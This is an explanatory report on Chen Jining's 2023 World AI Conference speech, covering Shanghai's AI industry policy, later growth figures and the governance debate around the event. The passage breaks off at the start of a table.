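# Chen Jining's opening speech at the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

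## What was the occasion, and who was speaking?

On 6 July 2023 Chen Jining, then Communist Party Secretary of Shanghai, gave a speech at the opening of the city's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). He covered Shanghai's plans for its AI industry and the governance, safety and ethics of AI. It was the first WAIC since Chen had taken the city's top post, and it came seven months after the release of ChatGPT, when Chinese companies were rushing out rival products. No full transcript is known, so any account of the speech depends on what newspapers and government websites printed. In November 2026 the party's disciplinary commission placed Chen under investigation.

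### The conference

Shanghai has hosted WAIC every year since 2018. The first edition drew 72,000 guests from more than 40 countries, according to China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025). The second featured a conversation between Jack Ma, founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, and Elon Musk of Tesla. An editorial in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2023), published the morning the 2023 edition opened, reported that the first five editions had totaled more than 600,000 in-person visitors and more than 200 industrial projects, with a combined investment of over 70 billion yuan. Scientists do discuss research at WAIC, but its attendance and investment figures are typical of a trade fair.

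A Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) press release of 29 June named eight hosts, all public bodies: the city government, China's economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission), its internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration), the ministries for industry and for science, the national academies of science and of engineering, and the China Association for Science and Technology. The day after the opening ceremony, Wenhui Daily (2023) reported that the guests had included a vice-minister of education, Hong Kong's financial secretary, a deputy head of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and a Venezuelan vice-minister of science. Chen was therefore speaking to the central government and foreign officials as well as to the exhibiting companies.

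The 2023 edition ran from 6 to 8 July at the World Expo site, with branch venues in the Pudong, Xuhui and Minhang districts. More than 400 companies exhibited across 50,000 square metres, both records for the event, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2023). Xu (2023) reported in *科技之光点亮世界人工智能大会*, a preview for Wenhui Daily, that 134 of the exhibitors were at their first WAIC. According to the same preview, the roughly 1,400 invited guests included four winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), one Nobel laureate, 80 members of national academies, more than 50 executives of leading companies and the heads of 86 "unicorns", or start-ups worth over a billion dollars.

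Xie, Shen and Huang (2023), in *China's AI industry achieves fruitful outcomes*, counted 133 forums and over 177,000 visits at the 2023 conference. They also reported 32 investment projects worth 28.8 billion yuan and 11 billion yuan of intended purchases, not all of which may have become sales. These were records at the time. WAIC has roughly doubled in size since. The organisers of the 2026 edition announced an exhibition of more than 100,000 square metres in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai set to host record world AI event* (2026), and over 400,000 people came, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). In 2024 the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to the conference's name.

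The theme for 2023 was "Intelligent Connectivity, Generating Future". Wenhui Daily's editorial explained that the first half was the usual slogan and the second half referred to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. So the main attraction was a display of more than 30 "large models", a literal translation of *da moxing*. This is the usual Chinese term for an AI model trained on broad data with a great deal of computing power, such as the models behind chatbots. The essay *人工智能大模型* (2023), in a Hong Kong journal, gave "foundation model" as the English equivalent but noted that people disagreed about the definition. English-language coverage of WAIC also used different terms. The city's press release referred to 30 "foundation models", while Global Times' *30 large-language models on display at 2023 WAIC* (2023) used the narrower term for models that work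 with text. Most of the well-known Chinese models were there, including Baidu's Wenxin, Alibaba's Tongyi, Huawei's Pangu and iFlytek's Spark.

Chen shared the opening programme with Xu Xiaolan, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, and with several people better known in AI. Musk spoke by video link about robots and self-driving cars. Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, discussed ethics and governance with the head of a Chinese chip company and argued that open source was the only way to make AI platforms safe and useful. Executives from Huawei and Microsoft China also spoke.

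### The Party Secretary

In a Chinese city the party secretary outranks the mayor. Gong Zheng, Shanghai's mayor in 2023, was also deputy secretary of the city's party committee, under Chen. The party's Central Committee appoints the secretary, and since at least 2007 every holder of the Shanghai post has also sat on the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the national party. Several secretaries rose higher, including Jiang Zemin, who later led the party, Zhu Rongji, who later led the government, and Xi Jinping, who held the Shanghai post for seven months in 2007. Chen's immediate predecessor, Li Qiang, who had also addressed WAIC as Party Secretary, was China's premier by the summer of 2023.

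Chen's speech set out what the city intended to do, in front of the ministries that would have to support it, and much of its vocabulary was older than his time in Shanghai. The clearest case is the slogan "Shanghai highland", the city's name for its aim of becoming a leading centre of AI. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划* (2021), the city's five-year plan for the AI industry, already contained the full formula: a "Shanghai highland" for AI "with greater international influence". Chen used the same formula at WAIC. A version of it also appears in Article 4 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), the local regulation on promoting AI, along with the principle of "technology for good" (*keji xiangshan*), the idea that technology should serve human welfare. Chen used that phrase in the speech too. The city's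 legislators passed the regulation on 22 September 2022, five weeks before he arrived.

The central party leadership also backed the policy. *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）* (2023), the same commission's list of model AI applications, described AI as one of three industries, along with integrated circuits and biomedicine, that Shanghai was developing as a task from Xi Jinping, the party's General Secretary. It also cited a recent Politburo meeting that had called for attention to general-purpose AI. Chen was a member of the Politburo, so on this subject he was passing on the position of a body he belonged to. This makes it hard to separate his opinions from the policy. A phrase that matches the 2021 plan is weak evidence of what he personally thought. A new emphasis is somewhat better evidence, although it could also have come from whoever drafted the text.

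Another difficulty is that Chinese officials' speeches usually reach the public as readouts. These are summaries by a government office or state media outlet, whose writers may paraphrase, reorder or leave things out. Wenhui Daily's report of a meeting on 5 July, the day before WAIC opened, is a good example. Chen and the mayor spent that afternoon with AI specialists who were advising the city on general-purpose AI. The newspaper named 26 experts who spoke, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the computer-vision researcher Tang Xiaoou, and noted that the city's leaders listened carefully and took notes. However, it attributed no remarks to any individual expert and reduced their contributions to one sentence listing topics. It gave Chen's remarks several paragraphs, mostly strings of short instructions without quotation marks, so a reader cannot tell how closely they follow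 what he said.

Chen's background was technical, though not in AI. He trained as an environmental engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing and earned a doctorate at Imperial College London. His thesis was on modelling and controlling the activated sludge process, in which bacteria clean sewage. He returned to Tsinghua in 1998, taught the modelling of environmental systems, and was the university's president from 2012 to 2015. Tsinghua is a centre of Chinese AI research, and one of its laboratories later worked on the large model ChatGLM. After his presidency, Chen was minister of environmental protection until 2017 and then mayor of Beijing until October 2022, when the party moved him to Shanghai.

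Chen had run Beijing's government for five years before taking charge of Shanghai. That matters for a speech about making Shanghai a leading AI city, because Beijing was ahead in the field. A later Shanghai research briefing, *上海人工智能研究需关注细分领域的创新动力*, found that Beijing had far more AI scholars, papers and research institutions than any other Chinese city, and placed Shanghai at the head of the second tier.

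### Chinese AI in the middle of 2023

OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 Fudan University in Shanghai released MOSS, the first conversational large model a Chinese institution had made public, according to Wenhui Daily's *上海持续推进人工智能高地建设，以引领姿态迎风弄潮* (2023). Others followed within weeks. Shanghai alone produced a general-purpose system from SenseTime, a weather-forecasting model called Fengwu and a medical model from the local branch of China Unicom. By 3 July, when Xinmin Evening News' *“百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* (2023) previewed the conference, Chinese companies, universities and institutes had released dozens of models, and the newspaper wrote of a "war of a hundred models". It also recalled that the AI buzzword of the previous year had been "metaverse". Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, said in late June that nearly a hundred generative-AI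 firms had appeared in China in about six months, according to Tsinghua AIR's *2023夏季达沃斯|张亚勤:AI时代要给创业者、科研人员、企业更多信心* (2023).

People in the field openly acknowledged that quantity had not brought China level with the United States. In *ChatGLM*, a set of slides from Tsinghua, Dong (2023) told colleagues that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had exposed a generation gap in Chinese work on large models. An official index released at WAIC ranked China second in AI innovation for the third year running, but the head of the institute behind it said that China still trailed the United States on most indicators, according to China Daily's *Event showcases nation's leading role, breakthroughs in artificial intelligence* (2023). SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory did present a model at the conference, InternLM, that had beaten ChatGPT in 35 assessments, according to City News Service's *WAIC shines spotlight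 on West Bund as AI highland* (2023). That was an achievement for a local laboratory, though OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in March.

Many Chinese companies were meanwhile turning from general chatbots to models for particular industries. A Tencent executive at WAIC said that a general model might solve 70 to 80 per cent of the problems in a hundred different settings and still not fully meet a company's needs in any one of them. The proposed remedy was better data. A corpus (*yuliao*) is the text or other data used to train a model, and Wenhui Daily (2023) described specialised corpora in a report on the exhibition as the "fuel" that large models needed. One exhibitor, the software company Transwarp, had spent three years collecting material on investment research before it launched a model for finance. Most people outside the field would not have known the word "corpus", but by July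 2023 it was part of industrial policy. Several organisations founded a Corpus Data Alliance for Foundation Model during the opening session, according to Shanghai Information Office's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023). Chen's speech named corpora alongside algorithms, chips and computing power.

Wenhui Daily's opening-day survey cited a report from a research centre under the Ministry of Science and Technology that put Shanghai in the country's first tier for large models, along with Beijing, Guangdong and Zhejiang. According to the city's own figures, also in the survey, the number of AI companies above the official size threshold rose from 183 in 2018 to 348 in 2022, and their output rose from 134 billion to 382.1 billion yuan. Xinmin Weekly's *产业经济高质量发展* (2022) had given 305.6 billion yuan for 2021, which implies growth of about 25 per cent in 2022.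 AI was still much smaller than biomedicine, which the magazine put at 700 billion yuan.

These output figures are less reliable than they look. Xu Xiaolan said at the opening ceremony that China's core AI industry was worth 500 billion yuan. If both numbers measured the same thing, Shanghai would have had about three quarters of the national industry, which nobody claimed. The city was presumably counting much more of its companies' business as AI. The year is also unclear. The Pudong New Area government's *Great potential for AI companies in Shanghai* (2024) gave the same count of 348 companies and almost the same output, 380 billion yuan, for 2023. Wenhui Daily printed its figures halfway through 2023, so they cannot cover that full year and more likely describe 2022.

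Before the conference, the city's figure for AI talent came from Wu Jincheng, the director of its economy and informatization commission. He said in September 2022 that Shanghai's AI workforce had grown from 100,000 to 180,000 since 2018 (Wang, 2022, *Major AI conference kicks off in Shanghai*). Xinmin Weekly put the city's share at a third of all AI talent in China. Officials have repeated that fraction ever since, while the reported workforce rose to 250,000 in 2024 and to nearly 300,000 in China Daily's *White paper details Shanghai's rise as AI manufacturing hub* (2026). Either the AI workforce in the rest of China grew at the same rate, or people are repeating a rounded figure without checking it.

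A large workforce does not necessarily include many top people. The Shanghai Science and Technology Development Research Center's *需关注上海 AI 顶尖人才的学术化倾向与产业界缺位* (2024) accepted the one-third figure but also looked at a ranking of the world's hundred most influential AI scholars, of whom the United States had 71 and China 11. The center warned that Shanghai's best people were concentrated in universities and largely missing from its companies.

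## What did Chen say about large models, development and Shanghai's AI industry?

In the available reports of the speech, Chen makes a general case for using AI across the economy and lists what Shanghai would support to build up its own AI industry, but he says nothing specifically about large models. The fullest account, in Wenhui Daily (2023), began on the front page and continued on page 3, but only the continuation is readily available. No copy of the front-page half has surfaced from Wenhui Daily or from the city's other main papers, Jiefang Daily and Xinmin Evening News.

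The headline that appears to belong to the continuation offers a clue to what is missing. It includes the phrases "lead goose effect" in empowering industries and "multiplier effect" on development. The first, which Xi Jinping had used for AI in 2018, describes one industry leading and others following. The second means that progress in AI raises output elsewhere in the economy by more than the AI industry's own growth. Chinese newspapers often take such phrases from the senior official's speech, so Chen may well have argued in the first half that AI drives growth in other industries, though the headline is not evidence that he used those words.

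One sentence from the missing half probably survives in English. In the China Daily report *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai*, He Qi (2023) quoted Chen as saying that the city needed to "leverage the power of AI to empower all industries more than ever before". In the next sentence of the quotation, Chen promised greater efforts to promote the healthy development of AI. That sentence matches the first line of Wenhui Daily's continuation. If the two sentences were consecutive in the speech, the first came just before the page break.

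In the same sentence Chen named high-quality development, high-quality life and efficient governance as purposes for AI. All three are stock policy phrases. "High-quality development" is the party's term for growth that comes from better technology and higher productivity, not just more investment. The other two refer to living standards and the running of the city, so "all industries" covered government offices as well as factories. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization divided its 2023 list of model AI applications in much the same way, into the economy, daily life and city governance. It wanted more convenient digital public services under daily life and, under governance, a better system for monitoring the city's "vital signs", meaning data on how the city is operating.

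Chen then said the city aimed to become an AI "Shanghai highland" with greater international influence, repeating the wording of the 2021 plan. The available text includes no measure of influence and no criterion for when Shanghai would have become a highland. Vice-minister Xu Xiaolan, the other official whose remarks the newspaper summarised, said Shanghai was already a highland for the industry.

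### Long-term commitment and agility

The readout then sets out three pairs of aims, the last on governance and security. The first is long-term commitment and agility. According to Wenhui Daily, Chen called for a long view, "strategic resolve" and attention to foundational work. He also wanted the city to act faster, adapt how it makes decisions as technology and industry change, and adjust its priorities and direction in good time.

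These aims can conflict. A chip company needs many years of steady support. Enflame, a Shanghai designer of AI chips founded in 2018, had developed four generations of chip architecture and five data-centre chips by 2026, according to Xinhua's *九年之约，上海“日新日异”迈向“AI之城”* (2026). A city that changed its priorities with every fashion would have dropped it early on. But Shanghai wrote its five-year AI plan in 2021, before ChatGPT, and a government that simply carried out the plan would have been slow to respond to large models. Chen's answer, judging by the summary, was to keep the foundations fixed and review the targets of current work more often.

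He may have said more about how this would work, but the newspaper's summary does not specify which body would make the decisions or how often it would meet, or give an example of a priority the city would drop. A procedure for changing course is one of the more interesting ideas in the readout, but without those details it is hard to distinguish from a wish to be flexible.

The idea reappeared in Shanghai's government work report for 2026, which called for greater "strategic agility" in planning frontier science and technology (China Securities Journal, 2026). Chen was still Party Secretary then, so the phrase may reflect his own preference, or the same drafting office may have reused it.

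### Key technologies and an open ecosystem

The second pair is breakthroughs in key technologies and an open ecosystem. Here the readout is more concrete. Chen promised to use the strength of the whole city, gather resources from all sides and encourage "all forms" of work on four things:

- **Algorithms** are the methods by which a model learns from data and produces its output. Shanghai had opened an algorithm innovation park that March, according to Shanghai Daily's *New AI facilities debut at GAIDC conference in Shanghai* (2023).
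- **Chips** are the specialised processors that do the calculations. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which made domestic designs more important.
- **Computing power** (*suanli*) is the capacity of many such chips working together in data centres. A company can have a good algorithm and still be unable to train a large model because it cannot rent enough of this capacity. Guangming Daily (2023) described supply as increasingly tight that autumn.
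- **Corpora**, or training data, take work to build. A developer has to collect, clean and label the material and obtain the right to use it.

To develop the ecosystem, Chen also wanted to "open" more application scenarios, which in Chinese industrial policy usually means that a hospital, factory or public agency lets AI companies try their products on real work. The companies get a first customer and often useful data. The commission's list put applications of large models first, in fields including manufacturing, finance, medicine and education. Chen also called for more cooperation between organisations doing research and for competitive industrial clusters, which are groups of related companies close enough together to share suppliers, staff and services.

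"Open" in this passage therefore means access to customers and partners. It does not necessarily mean open-source software, which Yann LeCun recommended at the same ceremony but which the available part of the readout does not mention.

The speech also contains no budget, numerical target or deadline for any of these items, and it does not assign them to a department. Opening speeches don't usually include such details, which came in later documents. In October 2023 five city departments issued *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), a set of measures on large models that promised special rewards for major results and support for research on new model architectures and training methods. In July 2026 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization issued measures on AI in manufacturing that offer up to 20 million yuan for work on core technologies such as industrial large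 models and up to 10 million yuan for security products to go with them.

The commission's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), a call for subsidy applications, shows what "support" can mean for a small company. It offers three kinds of voucher, one each to help pay for rented computing power, the use of someone else's large model, and purchased corpora. In each case the supplier must be unrelated to the applicant, presumably so that companies cannot collect subsidies by selling to themselves. Two of the vouchers correspond directly to items on Chen's list, though the city introduced this round three years later under a different programme.

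### Xu Xiaolan's remarks and the new bodies

In the surviving reports, Xu, rather than Chen, spoke about large models. The vice-minister said that general-purpose AI, with large models as its leading example, would become a "root technology" of the intelligent industries and part of the economy's infrastructure, according to Wenhui Daily. Xu's ministry wanted a complete domestic supply chain, from chips through algorithm frameworks (the software that developers use to build models) to the large models themselves, China Securities Journal (2023) reported. It also wanted hardware and software to work better together. Xu said that China had more than 4,300 AI companies, according to the same newspaper. Xu also promised new industrial policies and AI applications to support manufacturing, according to China Daily.

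Chen and Xu both listed algorithms and chips. Xu also listed frameworks, which the available summary of Chen's speech does not mention. Chen also listed corpora, computing power and places to try out products, all of which a city government can help provide fairly directly.

Before the ceremony, Chen toured the exhibition with the mayor and the ministry officials. Wenhui Daily reported that they heard about chips, large models and humanoid robots, and saw how work on general-purpose models was progressing. They stopped at the stands of the financial group CITIC, the payments company Ant Group and the internet company Tencent.

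Two of the bodies launched at the ceremony dealt with large models. The corpus alliance was presumably meant to ease a data shortage, since publishers, companies and public agencies each held useful data and no single model developer could easily get all of it. The other body, which Shanghai Information Office called the Large Model Assessment and Collaborative Innovation Center, was for testing models. Independent tests would have been useful to buyers, who faced dozens of new models, each praised by its maker. The reports of the ceremony do not describe the members, funding or methods of either body. The ceremony also included the launch of an industrial fund linked to the telecoms company China Mobile and a United Nations alliance on AI in manufacturing.

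Wenhui Daily had already reported in its preview that corpus alliances and a testing platform were expected. The idea therefore predated Chen's speech, and his mention of corpora accompanied a launch the organisers had planned.

### What happened to Shanghai's AI industry afterwards

On 28 September 2023, twelve weeks after the speech, Shanghai opened Mosu Space, a hub for large-model companies on the Xuhui riverside. According to Guangming Daily, the city and the district together provided five shared services there: open data, testing, allocation of computing power, financing and general business support. This is close to the cluster Chen had described, where young companies could get the expensive inputs they lacked. Such a project takes time to prepare, so officials had probably begun work on it before July.

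In its report on science and technology in 2025, the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality counted more than 150 large-model companies in the hub. By July 2026 Xinhua reported over 300 tenants, which may include other kinds of company. It said their annual revenue had grown more than 1,200 per cent in a year, though growth that fast usually starts from a small base.

The commission's report also described a public portal for corpus services, the first of its kind in China, along with ten group standards and three industry standards for corpora. An open collection of training text in Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese was also released. Zhang Ying, a city official, put Shanghai's computing capacity at more than 200,000 petaflops in October 2026, according to TMTPost's *上海累计超过200款大模型完成备案* (2026). A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. Zhang also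 counted more than 330,000 AI workers.

The number of registered models is a popular but rather poor measure of success. Chinese regulators generally require a company to register a generative model before offering it to the public. The 2025 report gave a total of 137 for Shanghai, and Zhang gave more than 200 in October 2026. The registration system only took effect in August 2023, after the speech, so the count could only go up. Registration is also permission to operate, and a mediocre model counts as much as an excellent one. Xinhua's figure of 196 generative AI services at the end of June 2026 uses a different word for registration, which regulators apply to services built on already registered models, so it isn't part of the same series and can't be added to the other figures.

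Shanghai was not first even by this measure. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, said in January 2026 that the capital had consistently led Chinese cities in the number of registered models, according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026).

Shanghai's companies are stronger evidence of its success than Xi Jinping's approval, because investors had to risk their own money on them. Several of the city's chip designers, including Biren and MetaX, went public from late 2025, and the model developer MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026) recounted that Xi, on a visit in April 2025, told Shanghai to sum up its successful experience of building an AI industry around large models. That made the city an official example for others to follow, but it was a political judgement rather than an assessment of results.

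Output has grown too, though not steadily. In January 2026 the city estimated that its AI industry's output had exceeded 550 billion yuan in 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). By July the figure in Xinhua's report was over 637 billion, from 394 companies above the official size threshold, a rise of 39.5 per cent in a year. That implies about 457 billion yuan for 2024. Xinhua gave 380 billion for 2022, so if the figures are comparable, output grew by slightly less than 10 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, before the 39.5 per cent rise in 2025. The number of companies rose by only 46 between the 2022 and 2025 counts, so most of the increase came from higher output per company.

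The timing is another reason not to credit the speech with the results, because growth was slowest in the period closest to it. The later boom had many possible causes, including better models, national policy and a worldwide rush of AI investment. Shanghai's own programme also began before Chen arrived.

Shanghai's AI industry grew 21.8 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *简报丨上海人工智能产业上半年增速达21.8%* (2026). The city now has a numerical goal of the kind missing from the readout. People's Daily Online reported that the city's plans to 2030, published in August 2026, list AI among the industries it intends to build into trillion-yuan clusters. Reaching a trillion yuan by 2030 would take growth of about 9.5 per cent a year from the 2025 figure, roughly the pace of the two slow years.

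## What did Chen say about safety, ethics and international cooperation?

Wenhui Daily's summary of the speech covers safety and ethics only in its last sentence. Chen said, in rough translation, that Shanghai should better coordinate development and governance, and openness and security. He said the city should hold to the principle of technology for good and help improve the standards, safety guidelines and ethical norms for AI, so that AI better benefits humanity.

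"Coordinate" (*tongchou*) is the usual official word for pursuing two aims together when neither can be dropped. Coordinating development and governance fairly clearly means that the industry should grow and the rules should keep up. "Openness" is vaguer, since the Chinese word can refer to foreign trade and investment, shared data or published software. The sentence does not indicate which aim should give way when two conflict, for example when a hospital could help an AI company by handing over patient records.

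The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. In English, writers on AI often use "safety" for preventing a system from doing harm through accidents or its own behaviour, and "security" for protecting systems, or a country, from attackers. Chen uses *anquan* twice in his sentence, and the translator has to choose an English word each time. "Security" sounds natural next to openness, and "safety" next to guidelines. The same ambiguity arises in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published that October. Its official English version calls on countries to put equal emphasis on development and "security", and the Chinese text also uses *anquan* for a quality of the technology itself, alongside reliability, controllability and fairness.

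The available half of the readout does not mention any specific danger, such as people losing control of AI, fake content, lost jobs or criminal misuse. The phrase "technology for good" does little to identify one, because it can cover almost any worthy cause. At a women's forum during the conference, for example, the engineer Liu Jie said that guiding AI towards good included gender equality, Wenhui Daily reported.

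### Li Qiang's speech in 2021

Li Qiang said more about governance when he opened WAIC as Party Secretary two years earlier, at least according to the newspapers. Xinmin Evening News (2021) reported that he called for "safer, agile governance" and for better systems of laws, standards and supervision. Together, these would form a "Shanghai plan" that would contribute the city's wisdom to global AI governance. He also asked for a rational response to risks and closer cooperation with foreign cities, companies and research institutions.

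Li and Chen both spoke of technology for good and of benefiting humanity, and both wanted better standards. Li listed laws and supervision, while Chen listed safety guidelines and ethical norms, which usually have less legal force. Li used a single pair of terms, development and security, and Chen used two pairs. Li applied the word "agile" to governance, while Chen applied it to how the city made decisions about its industry. The words "risk" and "global governance" do not appear in the surviving half of Chen's readout.

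The evidence is too weak to show that Shanghai had become less interested in regulating AI. Chen may have discussed risks or global governance in the missing half of the report. The city had also passed its AI regulation in September 2022, so he had less reason to call for new laws in 2023.

The reports of Li's speech also show how much a summary can leave out. The city's own English version, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Global experts in the field of artificial intelligence gathered in Shanghai today* (2021), covered the digital economy and the "Shanghai highland" but left out the whole passage on laws, standards and supervision. It mentioned governance only as "intelligent governance", which means using AI to run the city. Someone who had read only that version would think Chen had introduced the subject.

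### Musk, LeCun and the national rules

Elon Musk was much more specific at the same opening. According to Wenhui Daily, he said machines' computing power was growing so fast that humans would do a shrinking share of all the thinking on Earth. He expected robots to outnumber people one day and said everyone had to be careful to ensure they were beneficial. His main concern was artificial general intelligence, which he described as computer intelligence smarter than all humans. He said a "superintelligence" with thousands or even millions of these advanced computers would be more capable than people and would carry risks, so it needed regulation. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk lauds China's AI prowess while warning of tech's dangers* (2023) also led with his call for more oversight. Neither report explains what the regulators should do.

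Yann LeCun proposed open source as the answer, and Huanqiu's summary of his argument happens to use two of Chen's terms, *anquan* and *xiangshan* ("for good"). LeCun was far less worried than Musk about machines taking over. HKUST, a Hong Kong university where he gave a keynote later that year, opened its account of the event with the messages that human-level AI was years or decades away and that robots would not take over the world.

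Musk and LeCun disagreed about where the danger comes from. If it comes from systems that are smarter than people, publishing them increases the danger, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. If such systems are far off, openness has clear advantages, because outsiders can find faults and no single company controls the technology. Chen's sentence is neutral between them, since someone who agreed with either man could support safety guidelines.

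Zhang Bo, a veteran AI researcher at Tsinghua, was more concerned with faults in current AI systems. He told the conference that he had asked ChatGPT for the words of his university's song, corrected its invented answer, and received more nonsense each time he asked again. Wenhui Daily reported that he considered governing generative AI unavoidable because these systems make mistakes without detecting them and give very different answers when the prompt changes. Zhang wanted researchers to find out how the models work internally.

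The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are dated 10 July, four days after Chen's speech, and took effect on 15 August. Article 3 commits the state to placing equal emphasis on development and security and to combining innovation with governance. This is close to Chen's wording, which is not surprising, since four of the seven agencies that issued the measures also hosted WAIC.

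The measures are much more concrete than the speech. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must keep it from producing banned content, including calls to overturn the socialist system, and must take steps against discrimination. They must get their training data from lawful sources. When a company finds illegal output, it must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment.

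Most of this concerns content, personal data and public order. No article deals with an AI system escaping human control. The measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally. Chen's sentence is too short to show whether he meant by *anquan* what the regulators meant. If he did, his "safety guidelines" had little to do with Musk's superintelligence.

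### International cooperation

The surviving half of the readout contains almost nothing on international cooperation beyond the word "openness", the hope of greater international influence and a closing reference to humanity. In it, Chen does not name a partner country, propose a joint project or mention the United Nations. Officials usually welcome foreign guests at the start of a speech, so he may have said more in the missing half.

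The conference was more international than Chen's speech. Its main display of cooperation was the launch of AIM-Global, an alliance on AI in industry and manufacturing run by the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). UNIDO (2023) listed Shanghai's government among the founding partners. UNIDO's deputy head, Ciyong Zou, said the alliance would support research, develop ethical guidelines and make policy recommendations. The plan for ethical guidelines overlaps with Chen's interest in ethical norms, but Shanghai's membership does not show what Chen said about the alliance.

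Wenhui Daily also listed a "centre of excellence" among the bodies that started work at the 2023 ceremony, but UNIDO (2024) reported that its director general inaugurated the alliance's centre of excellence at WAIC 2024.

A UN official and a Venezuelan vice-minister were in the audience, but American companies were more cautious about taking part. Qualcomm, the chip designer, was the only foreign sponsor in 2023, whereas IBM, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had all sponsored the 2019 conference, according to SCMP's *Global Impact*. Huanqiu reported that Qualcomm and a University of Cambridge team each won one of the five top awards at the opening.

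### Chen and WAIC's governance role after 2023

WAIC's organisers had for some time wanted it to be a place to discuss governance. In 2021 Li Qiang called it a "governance chamber", among other things, and that year's programme included a conversation about global AI governance with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. In 2024, when "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" became part of the conference's name, Li returned as premier to open it. *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he called for an international mechanism that all countries could join and for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable". The conference also issued a Shanghai Declaration on global AI governance. The ministry's account mentions Chen only as an attendee.

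This changed the Party Secretary's role at the conference. In 2021 and 2023, the city's leader had given the official speech on how AI should be governed. Premier Li now gave that speech, and he also opened the 2025 conference, where China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan (Geopolitechs, 2025). Chen's recorded statements on governance from this period come from meetings with visitors.

The most relevant of these took place on 24 July 2025, when Chen met experts including Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and is one of the best-known people warning that AI could take control from humans. Chen told the group that experts should pool their knowledge through WAIC to develop a robust governance framework and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts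 AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). This explained the purpose of cooperation more clearly than the 2023 sentence did, but it still did not name a danger. The city's summary does not record whether Hinton raised one.

Hinton did raise it in public two days later. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025), he told the conference that the techniques for training an AI that does not want to take control may be "moderately independent" of those for making it smarter. If he is right, rival countries could share some safety methods without giving away their best technology, which would be a practical basis for the cooperation Chen had asked for.

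By 2026 the conference had produced an institution. On 16 July, the day before that year's conference opened, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). The newspaper described the organization's purpose in three words Chen had used with Hinton: beneficial, safe and equitable. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the 2026 conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China considered the offer to developing countries more attractive than most, but she was not yet convinced because China's earlier technology governance bodies had not been especially successful.

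In his keynote speech that year, Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, called it Xi's first known mention of that risk in connection with AI specifically. She was not sure he meant the same thing as safety researchers elsewhere, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

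Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another consultancy, wrote in the same collection that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly and dutifully. In her view, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, and took it more seriously as the gap closed. Chen's 2023 speech, which left safety to one sentence at the end, fits her description well, and Chinese models were still behind at the time.

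On 18 July 2026, a day after Xi's speech, Chen met Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning. Chen called for open collaboration in basic research and training so that AI could better serve humanity, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap* (2026). Its summary of his remarks does not mention safety or loss of control. The 2026 WAIC was Chen's last before the party began investigating him in November for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws", according to Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026).

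## How was the speech reported, and what remains of the record?

News outlets paid little attention to Chen's speech. Of seven reports that Chinese state and party media published on 6 and 7 July 2023, only three include any of his words, and only Wenhui Daily's includes his remarks on safety and ethics. Wenhui Daily's summary is therefore the main evidence for the speech. The party began investigating Chen in November 2026, and since then it has been unclear how much of the official record remains online.

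### Coverage in July 2023

Two national outlets that write for foreign readers did not mention Chen. Xinhua's *Record number of companies attend global AI conference in Shanghai* (Li, Zhou and Gong, 2023) relied on one official at the ceremony, vice-minister Xu Xiaolan, who said that China's total computing power ranked second in the world and that more than 2,500 digital workshops and factories had raised production efficiency by 34.8 per cent. *World Artificial Intelligence Conference kicks off in Shanghai* (2023), from China's international state broadcaster, CGTN, described the exhibition and quoted nobody. Reporters may have written much of both stories beforehand, since Xinhua's photograph came from the 2022 conference and CGTN wrote that the guests "have confirmed their attendance".

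| Report | Chen | Safety or ethics | Musk |
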